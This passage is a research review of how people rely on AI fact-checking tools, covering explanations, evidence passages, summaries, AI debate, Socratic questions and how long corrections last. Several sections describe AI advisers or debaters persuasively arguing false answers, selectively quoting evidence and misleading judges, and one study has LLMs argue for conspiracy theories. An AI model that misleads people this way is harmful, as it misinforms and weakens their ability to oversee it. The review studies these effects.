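The explanations of uncertainty may also have been too poor to test the idea fairly. The AI was only 35% certain of its correct verdict that a scone can provide a third of a person's recommended daily calories. Its explanation listed three reasons, all of which supposedly increased its certainty, so it didn't explain why the figure was so low. For a claim that windmills may never generate as much energy as it took to build them, the explanation quoted "will 'never generate' the energy invested" as support, but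 the quote came from a headline denying that a professor had said this. One participant described some of the explanations as "very contradictory and confused".

### Possible reasons for the small effect

All but three of the 208 participants opened some of the evidence shown beside the verdict, whereas most people in the experiment by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues never clicked a link. Warren and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to open a box on the same screen than to visit another website.

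But explanations of the verdict also made people read less of the evidence. The share who opened all of it fell from 83% to 57%, a statistically significant drop. Some people evidently read the explanation instead of the passages. This could have increased overreliance, unless the explanations also helped those who still read the passages find the relevant sentences.

When participants reported using the evidence, they followed the AI's advice 50% of the time, compared with 64% when they didn't. People may open a passage because they already doubt the verdict, so this difference doesn't prove that the evidence made them more careful. The figures also combine correct and incorrect advice, so some of the difference could come from participants rejecting correct verdicts.

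The explanations quoted the passages, which made them easier to check than a summary in the AI's own words. "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic," one participant wrote. But Warren and colleagues warn that selective quotation, as in the tea-bag explanation, could be highly persuasive, especially if the evidence is too long for most people to read.

The question participants answer may matter as much as the evidence they see. In early trials, they judged whether each claim was true or false, and they tended to read the passages and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore changed the question, which directed attention back to the AI's output. But "do more research" was a safe choice because participants didn't have to do any research. They chose it for 27% of the correct verdicts, and if someone half convinced by a wrong explanation chose it, the researchers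 would count that as resisting the error.

The experiment can't show how much each of these features contributed, because all three groups had the same evidence and the same choice. No group went without evidence, so the experiment can't establish that evidence reduced overreliance.

The instructions also simplified the task. Participants had to set aside what they knew and assume that the passages were reasonably reliable, so they only had to judge whether a verdict followed from its evidence. People who read about a claim online must also decide whether to believe the evidence. The researchers had removed source names, and some participants treated statistics as a sign of quality, so a passage with invented numbers might have impressed them too.

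Reading evidence takes time. Sessions averaged 30 minutes for eight claims and a questionnaire, or at most 3.7 minutes per claim. This is consistent with Si and colleagues' experiment, where people took about one minute per claim with an explanation alone and 2.7 minutes when they also had passages to read.

### Passages, summaries and full documents

Designers of a tool that shows evidence have to decide how much to show. Irons and colleagues had people check AI answers about research on threatened animals using a full article, three passages from it or an AI explanation. One of the wrong answers gave the location of a Scottish study as Alberta, Canada.

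| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

(The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers follow from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly.)

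People caught many more errors with the passages than with an explanation, but they took about 8 seconds longer and their acceptance of correct answers was 14 points lower.

People rated the explanations, the passages and the article as similarly trustworthy, but the explanations raised trust in the AI whose answers were being checked. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments (4.1 or 4.2 out of 5), so those who missed most of the errors didn't realize they were doing worse.

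Irons and colleagues relate this to research on automation. They argue that a machine usually helps people when it gathers information, but makes them less likely to notice its errors when it recommends a decision. The three passages provided information but did not recommend a decision.

The way the program chose passages may also have made people more cautious. It looked for paragraphs that shared words with the answer. If an answer wrongly placed a study in Alberta, no paragraph would confirm it, and a reader could reasonably reject it. Rejecting unsupported answers works when the answer has to be somewhere in one article, but when a tool searches the web, support may be missing only because the search didn't find it. Readers with passages were especially reluctant to accept lists and summaries, perhaps because three paragraphs often didn't contain everything needed to check them.

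These results describe people who used the help they were given, because the researchers excluded responses to articles where participants had opened too little of it. On a site where many readers ignore the passages, showing them would probably help catch fewer errors.

Another way to save time is to condense the evidence without giving a verdict. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers rate 120 statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact on its six-level scale, from "Pants on Fire" to "True". Each statement came with a list of web pages. When they clicked on a page, half of the 200 workers saw the full text and the other half saw a bullet-point summary by Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

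Both groups chose exactly the same level as PolitiFact 31% of the time, compared with the 17% expected from random guessing. Their average error was 1.27 levels with full pages and 1.30 with summaries, and the difference is well within chance. Summaries cut the time for 600 judgments from 23.67 hours to 20.50, or from about 2.4 minutes each to 2.1. In the same amount of time, workers could complete about 15% more judgments. (The paper's conclusion says "nearly double", which contradicts its own results.)

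Workers with summaries agreed with one another more, but they weren't more accurate. The most common of the five ratings for each statement matched PolitiFact's rating 38% of the time with summaries and 42% with full pages, again a difference that could be due to chance. Summaries may lead people toward the same interpretation whether or not it is right. Roitero and colleagues didn't separate faithful summaries from misleading ones, so their averages can't show what happens when the AI leaves out the crucial sentence.

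In about 85% of cases, workers opened just one link per statement, although at least ten pages were available. Shortening the pages didn't make them compare more sources. If the first result was misleading, most of them would not have opened a second.

### How an AI debate works

A tool can assign an AI to present the evidence against a verdict, so that readers don't have to find it themselves. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that exposing a false argument would be easier than defending one, so that a person could pick the right side without being an expert.

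Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. People who strongly support masks might reject it because it sounds like an argument against masks, even though it only compares two kinds.

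The person judging the debate first says whether the claim is true or false and how confident they are, from 0 to 100. One copy of GPT-4o then argues that the claim is true, citing sources, and a second copy argues that it is false. The judge can question either one, ask for clarification or point out a problem. This sequence happens three times, and each debater can respond to both the judge and its opponent. Without being told which side is right, the judge then gives a final answer, a new confidence rating and a written reason.

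The researchers compared this with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for an assigned side over three rounds. The adviser's side was right about half the time. The 68 judges came from a pool of 650 people. Half of them held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. Each format produced 448 sessions.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser, which put debate 10 points ahead. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptical ones. Both groups improved by about 7 points during debates, so the difference in advantage comes from how the single adviser affected each group.

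| Judges | After a right adviser | After a wrong adviser | All adviser sessions | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 29% | 56% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 47% | 64% | 69% |
| All | 84% | 37% | 60% | 70% |

(The first two columns combine the paper's results for advisers who agreed and disagreed with the judge's first answer.)

Wrong advisers misled mainstream judges much more often than they misled sceptical judges, so mainstream judges had more to gain from hearing the other side. The sceptical group's 4.7-point advantage isn't significant (p = 0.2), although a figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01. A statistical model gave only weak evidence that the benefit of debate depended on the judge's views (p = 0.13).

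The comparison also depends on how often the adviser is right. If *p* is the share of claims on which it argues for the right side, debate and a single adviser tie when

0.84*p* + 0.37(1 − *p*) = 0.70

which gives a *p* of about 0.70. If judges responded in the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would score about 79% with it, 9 points better than with a debate. The 10-point advantage therefore applies to an adviser no more reliable than a coin toss. Debate makes more sense for claims on which the AI is often wrong, or for cases where nobody knows how reliable it is.

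Judges also had a somewhat better idea of when they might be wrong after debates than after talking with a single adviser. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between their confidence and whether they were right, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after talking with an adviser. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than judges did after talking with an adviser.

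The main drawback is that sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, long enough to read explanations of about ten claims at the speed Si and colleagues measured. Few people would spend that long on a headline, though a moderator deciding whether to remove a widely shared post might.

### When the false side argues well

Debates sometimes misled people who had first answered correctly, because every debate includes an AI arguing for the wrong answer, but they did so much less often than a wrong adviser with no opponent. Mainstream judges abandoned about 13% of their correct first answers after debates, compared with 61% when a lone adviser argued against the correct answer.

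Debate also made the correct side less persuasive. Mainstream judges who started with a wrong answer corrected it 78% of the time when a lone adviser argued for the right one, but only about 43% of the time after a debate. Debate weakened the false side even more, so it had a net benefit, with mainstream judges correcting nearly two wrong answers for every right answer they gave up.

When one-sided advice was right, showing both sides lowered accuracy by similar amounts across experiments. Debate lowered it by 14 points compared with a single adviser. Si and colleagues' two-sided explanations, which readers couldn't question, also lowered it by 14 points compared with the ordinary explanation.

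Judges still chose the wrong side in about 30% of the debates. The false side could be hard to recognize because it also cited sources. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the arguments and found that debaters relied mostly on conflicting evidence and rarely on stories or empathy. Lone advisers did much the same whichever side they argued, though those arguing for the wrong answer appealed somewhat more often to critical thinking. When two studies disagree, a judge needs to know which is stronger. Looking for emotional language doesn't help with that, and the debaters disagree about it too.

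Letting the judge ask questions could help here, since a debater might struggle to defend an invented or irrelevant finding. But questioning was not enough by itself, because the single adviser also answered questions and still misled people. Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out what an answer left out.

It is unclear how newer models would change the balance. A stronger model might find the decisive flaw more reliably when arguing for the truth, but it might also leave fewer flaws to find when arguing for the false side. Both debaters here were the same 2024 model. Giving the false side the stronger model would be a harder test.

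The study also had no group that simply reconsidered its answers. Some of the 7-point improvement may come from spending 11 minutes thinking about a claim, although judges spent about as long with a single adviser and didn't improve overall.

### Asking a question instead of giving an answer

In a debate, an AI still tells people what to believe, even if it tells them two different things. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had the AI turn its explanation into a question. For example, instead of explaining that the tea-bag claim doesn't follow from its evidence because the evidence covers only most brands, the AI might ask, "If most brands use plastic, does it follow that all tea bags contain it?"

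In one experiment, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Those who saw questions identified flawed statements more accurately than those who saw ordinary explanations or had no help. They were also more inclined to verify the information with other sources, though people who want to check a claim don't always do so.

The statements tested reasoning, so questions about logic do little against a wrong explanation whose logic is sound. Training people to recognize invalid arguments has the same limit. A tool could also ask where a figure came from.

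*Questions* (2025) classifies a broader set of questions that a "reflection machine" could ask decision-makers, drawing on the Socratic method and research on explaining AI to people. In product design, Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends showing questions beside AI output, but warns that remedies for overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with real users.

Readers have to do more work when they get a question instead of a verdict. Accepting a correct verdict gives them the right answer in seconds, but with a question they may keep their first opinion or spend longer searching for the answer. Questions are most likely to help people who can answer them from what is already on the screen.

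### Explaining only when trust is low

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested a system that gave explanations only to people who distrusted the AI. These people may be ignoring good advice, whereas an explanation may make people who already trust the AI more gullible.

Each participant worked through 30 problems. They answered, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and could then change their answer. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. One group answered two-option school science questions, and a group of doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. The AI was right 64% or 71% of the time, depending on the version.

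Doctors' trust strongly predicted whether they accepted a diagnosis. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower.

The adaptive system showed a short explanation supporting the AI's answer only when a person's trust was 4 or below. At those low-trust moments, underreliance was 13–31% lower than among people who never saw explanations, and accuracy was 10–19% higher. These figures cover only problems on which the person and the AI initially disagreed, so the effect on all 30 problems would be smaller. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance also fell by 9–38%, so people weren't just agreeing with the AI more often, as they mostly did in the experiments that added explanations for everyone.

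Always showing explanations worked less well. It lowered the doctors' accuracy, and in one version of the science task it increased underreliance among people with low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that these participants had seen too many misleading explanations and stopped believing any of them.

For people whose trust was 9 or 10, the researchers had the AI give reasons why its answer might be wrong. This reduced overreliance by 10–23%. Making people wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer also helped, even though they got no new information. A message saying that the AI was thinking, shown to people with low trust before they saw its answer, made no difference.

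The results of the waiting experiment make the results for explanations harder to interpret. People who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and those without explanations didn't, so some of the improvement could come from the extra time. Even so, 15 seconds on some of the problems is much less time than 11 minutes on each claim.

The system also reduced both kinds of error in a test with a real LLM, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each group. Underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, so both remained common.

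Using this method for fact-checking would be difficult because it requires an estimate of how much the reader trusts the tool. The researchers tried five ways to infer trust from people's earlier answers and the AI's record, but none reliably identified when trust was very low or very high. Asking readers after every claim how much they trust the tool would work only if they were patient. The participants also learned the right answer after each problem, so their trust reflected how well the AI had done. Someone who reads a verdict on a news headline rarely finds out whether the verdict was right, and may distrust the AI for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

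## Whether corrected beliefs last and readers learn to judge alone

Most of the experiments described so far measured people's judgments within minutes of the AI's help. Someone who rejects a false headline then may believe it again a week later and may be no better at recognizing the next one.

A fact-checking AI can have three kinds of lasting effect. A corrected belief about one claim may persist, people may get better at judging claims the AI never discussed, or they may come to depend on the AI and judge worse without it. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes two measurements that separate learning from the usefulness of the tool. In simplified terms, they are:

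learning effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with the AI − later unaided accuracy after another activity

tool effect = accuracy with the AI − accuracy without it at the same point in time

The measured effect of practising with an AI depends on what it is compared with. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with an AI, 70% after checking claims themselves, and 60% after doing something unrelated. Practising with the AI therefore improves accuracy by 10 percentage points over no practice, but no more than practising alone does. If the same people score 20 points higher whenever the AI is available, the AI is useful to them, but that doesn't mean they have lost any skill.

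### How long a correction lasts

Hsu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Is Explanation the Cure?*, compared AI explanations with warning labels over one to two days, which they called the long term. Their 215 American participants judged four true and four false political claims, saw them again, and then judged them twice more. On the second viewing, one group saw a stop sign and a warning on each false claim. Another group saw the stop sign and a sentence by GPT-4 explaining what would have made the claim correct.

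| Added to false claims | Judged correctly before | Right after | One to two days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 40% | 72% | 66% |
| Explanation | 41% | 77% | 69% |
| Nothing | 40% | 38% | 38% |

The effects of both kinds of correction mostly lasted, and the small differences between them could easily be due to chance. But this was a weak test of explanations, because both groups saw the same stop sign and some people may not have read the text beside it. The researchers also checked the explanations for errors, labeled only false claims, and excluded people in the two correction groups who hadn't noticed any correction. The results therefore apply to people who noticed a correction and received correct advice. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison with a newer model and a longer delay.

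In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, Corbett and Tangen (2025) followed people for two months. Each of the 375 participants strongly believed at least one myth about psychology, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. One group discussed the myth they believed most strongly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another read a textbook-style passage about theirs, and a third chatted with the AI about something unrelated. The table shows average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who completed every survey.

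| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation about the myth | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Unrelated AI conversation | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

After two months, people who had discussed their myth with the AI still believed it much less than they had at the start. The gap between them and the group that had an unrelated conversation shrank from 33 points to 18, mostly because belief in the other group fell by 10 points. Some fall was likely even without a correction, because the researchers picked each person's highest-rated myth, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower the next time.

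The gap between the AI and textbook groups hardly shrank, from 9.9 points right after the intervention to 9.4 points two months later. Corbett and Tangen conclude that the groups had converged by then, because the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.10), but the study had too few people to confirm a gap of that size at the last survey. The textbook passages also addressed the myths only indirectly, so a direct rebuttal might have done better.

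*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of a lasting effect. Conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. Only the first of the study's two experiments included follow-ups, at ten days and two months.

*Science* published an expression of concern about this paper in 2026, after the researchers reported errors in their public dataset and inconsistencies in how they had screened participants. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that they told the journal the corrected results matched the originals in direction, significance and substantive size. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released the corrected data in September 2026 with the same conclusion about the two-month effect. The political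 scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments, but the article gives no follow-up results from them.

Two months may still be too short to call a change permanent. Studies of political attitudes have found that AI's effects fade substantially. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Changes in political attitudes may fade faster than factual corrections because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a political issue.

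It is also unclear how long false beliefs caused by AI last, because Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had LLMs argue for conspiracy theories and corrected participants immediately afterwards.

### Conspiracy theories about events in the news

An AI can draw on decades of evidence about an old conspiracy theory, but it has much less evidence to use just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within two weeks of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. The main analyses covered 472 Americans who held conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 who held such views about the second.

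Half of the participants discussed their theory with a version of Google's Gemini instructed to argue against it. A quarter read a list of 15 facts about the event, with news sources, and the rest debated with the AI whether cats or dogs make better companions. The table shows how much further participants' belief in their theory fell after the debunking conversation than after each alternative, on a scale from 0 to 100.

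| Compared with | Trump experiment | Kirk experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation about pets | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| List of facts | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The list therefore reduced belief by only about one point more than talking about pets. The debunking conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and, unlike the list, could respond to each person's own reasons for suspicion. The AI in them was also trying to persuade people, and in the Trump experiment it often argued for caution while so little was known. In Costello and colleagues' earlier tests of older theories, specific facts did the most to reduce belief, but such facts may not exist yet when a story is breaking.

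Models are also more likely to make errors about recent events. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly said that Kirk had not been murdered. The main analysis included these conversations, and excluding them did not substantively change the immediate effects.

The follow-up surveys asked about other conspiracy theories, so they measured whether scepticism spread to new topics rather than whether the original correction lasted. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. When the researchers surveyed 270 of the original believers about this second incident, those who had talked with the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth would be hidden from most people.

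The Kirk follow-up was larger and preregistered, and its results were weaker. About a month after the conversations, 872 people answered questions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. The debunking group's belief in conspiracies about the shooting was only 0.5 points lower than that of the other groups, a difference easily explained by chance. Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower (p = 0.044), but the difference fell to 2.3 points (p = 0.16) when the researchers adjusted for who had returned. The follow-ups together provide little evidence that debunking one theory makes people more sceptical of the next.

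### Judging new claims without help

In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) tested old and new claims separately. They built a fact-checking chatbot called Althea and randomly assigned 640 Americans to three groups. One group received a verdict with supporting evidence, another explored the evidence with the chatbot's guidance, and the third read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people to check the claims themselves, using whatever websites and tools they liked. Ten days later, participants judged claims without Althea.

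| Group | First session | Same claims, ten days later | New claims, ten days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.3% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 49.3% | 61.4% |
| Own search | 73.2% | not tested | 77.1% |

Much of the correction had faded after ten days. Among people who completed both sessions, the advantage of those who had seen a verdict with evidence over the news group fell from 27 points to 8. The effect faded much less in the conspiracy and psychology experiments, possibly because participants there had a whole conversation about one belief of their own, whereas people using Althea checked several claims they may not have cared about.

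On new claims, neither chatbot group did better than people who had only read the news. The reported tests imply a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a modest gain or loss is possible. But people clearly hadn't learned enough from one session to keep anything close to their 25-point advantage when judging new claims alone.

The people who had searched for themselves did much better on new claims, and Churina and colleagues conclude that unaided practice builds lasting skill better. That may be true, since people often remember more when they have to work out an answer. However, the researchers recruited this group at a different time from the others, and only 46% of its members returned, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, so those who came back may have been unusually keen or skilled. They also judged only five claims in the second session, not ten, and the researchers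 didn't record which sources they consulted.

Trattner summarizes another experiment in which 552 Americans practised judging ten health claims. One group saw the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim, a second had to examine evidence and give a first answer before seeing the verdict, and a third practised with sources and no AI. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI.

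Asking people for their own answer before showing them the verdict can reduce overreliance, but there was no sign that it helped them judge new claims. The group that answered first had 21% lower odds of judging a new claim correctly than the group that saw the verdict first. This difference was borderline (p = 0.052), so it isn't good evidence that answering first did harm.

Corbett and Tangen also found that two months after discussing one psychology myth with the AI, people were not significantly less likely to believe the myths they had not discussed. This is unsurprising, because the fact that people use their whole brain is little evidence about whether body language reveals lying.

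### A month of AI conversations about real and fabricated news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeatedly discussing news with an AI would help people tell real news from fabricated news on their own. Their 67 participants completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. An AI had generated the fabricated items.

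GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to persuade people of the right answer. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations they started with a wrong answer, and kept it in 99% of those they started with a right one. Accuracy rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points during the conversations.

The table shows how unaided accuracy changed over the month. All figures are in percentage points, although they appear as percentages in the paper's abstract.

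| Unaided judgments | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Start of session, before using the AI | −6.8 (could be chance) |
| End of session, on new items after using the AI | −15.3 |

The researchers conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation. The decline at the end of the sessions is too large to attribute to chance, but the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI. As Trattner also points out, this makes it hard to say what caused the decline.

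Harder items are one possible cause. The researchers divided 49 items among the three sessions, so the last session may have had more convincing fabrications. Fatigue, which the paper mentions, is another. People made their final judgments at the end of a 40-minute session, and in the second and third sessions they had six items to judge at that point instead of four. They may also have put in less effort once the task was familiar.

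Dropout is a less likely explanation. The analysis followed the same 67 people throughout, so a change in who took part can't account for their decline. But 28 of the 105 people recruited left early, and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so the results may not apply to less persistent people.

Accuracy on fabricated items fell by about 26 points over the month, while accuracy on real items barely changed. People therefore became worse at telling the two apart, at least on the items they saw. If they had just become readier to call everything real, their accuracy on real items would have risen.

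If using the AI had weakened people's skills, accuracy should also have declined at the start of later sessions, two weeks after they had last used it. Accuracy at the start of sessions fell by 3.5 points every two weeks, compared with 7.7 points at the end, and the smaller decline is uncertain. The researchers suggest that people were briefly dependent on the AI, or tired, and then partly recovered between sessions. But given the reported standard errors, the difference between the two declines could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.18).

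The study gives better evidence that people didn't learn much. After two sessions with a persuasive and accurate AI, they were no more accurate at the start of the third session than at the start of the first. Even this conclusion holds only if the items were about equally hard.

### Evidence of dependence

Rani and colleagues also looked for signs of dependence in participants' messages. The share that expressed agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over the month. But they had removed the six items that their system misjudged, so agreeing was nearly always the right response. The study therefore can't measure overreliance on wrong verdicts.

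The researchers sorted participants by how their comments changed and classified 14 of the 67 as becoming dependent. These categories don't seem very reliable, because the paper quotes one person's remark about being "fairly passive" as an example of both growing dependence and growing scepticism about the AI.

Their analysis of conversation styles is more useful as a source of ideas. When GPT-4o asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. Answering questions may let people practise the reasoning they need later. But the researchers examined 21 styles and didn't assign them at random, so a few such correlations could arise by chance.

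A drop in accuracy when an AI becomes unavailable doesn't by itself show dependence either. In the experiment Trattner describes, people who had seen the AI's verdict first judged 88.6% of claims correctly with the AI and 69.2% without it. People who had answered before seeing the verdict scored 92.1% with the AI and 64.3% without it. The AI was always right, so some drop was inevitable. People also always judged the claims without AI last, when they may have been tired.

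Research on other tasks shows that AI help can cause lasting harm but doesn't always. Trattner cites an experiment in which unrestricted AI help lowered students' later unaided scores in mathematics, while an AI tutor designed to support learning largely avoided this. Another experiment on a decision-making task found no later loss of skill. In a study of colonoscopies, doctors working without AI detected growths called adenomas in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards, though other changes over that period could explain the fall.

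To test for dependence in fact-checking, Trattner proposes randomly assigning people to practise with AI, practise without it, or do something unrelated, then testing everyone on new claims at least a week later. Such an experiment could also include wrong verdicts from the AI. In both Rani and colleagues' study and the one Trattner describes, the AI argued only for right answers, so neither study can show whether regular users become better or worse at catching an AI's mistakes.
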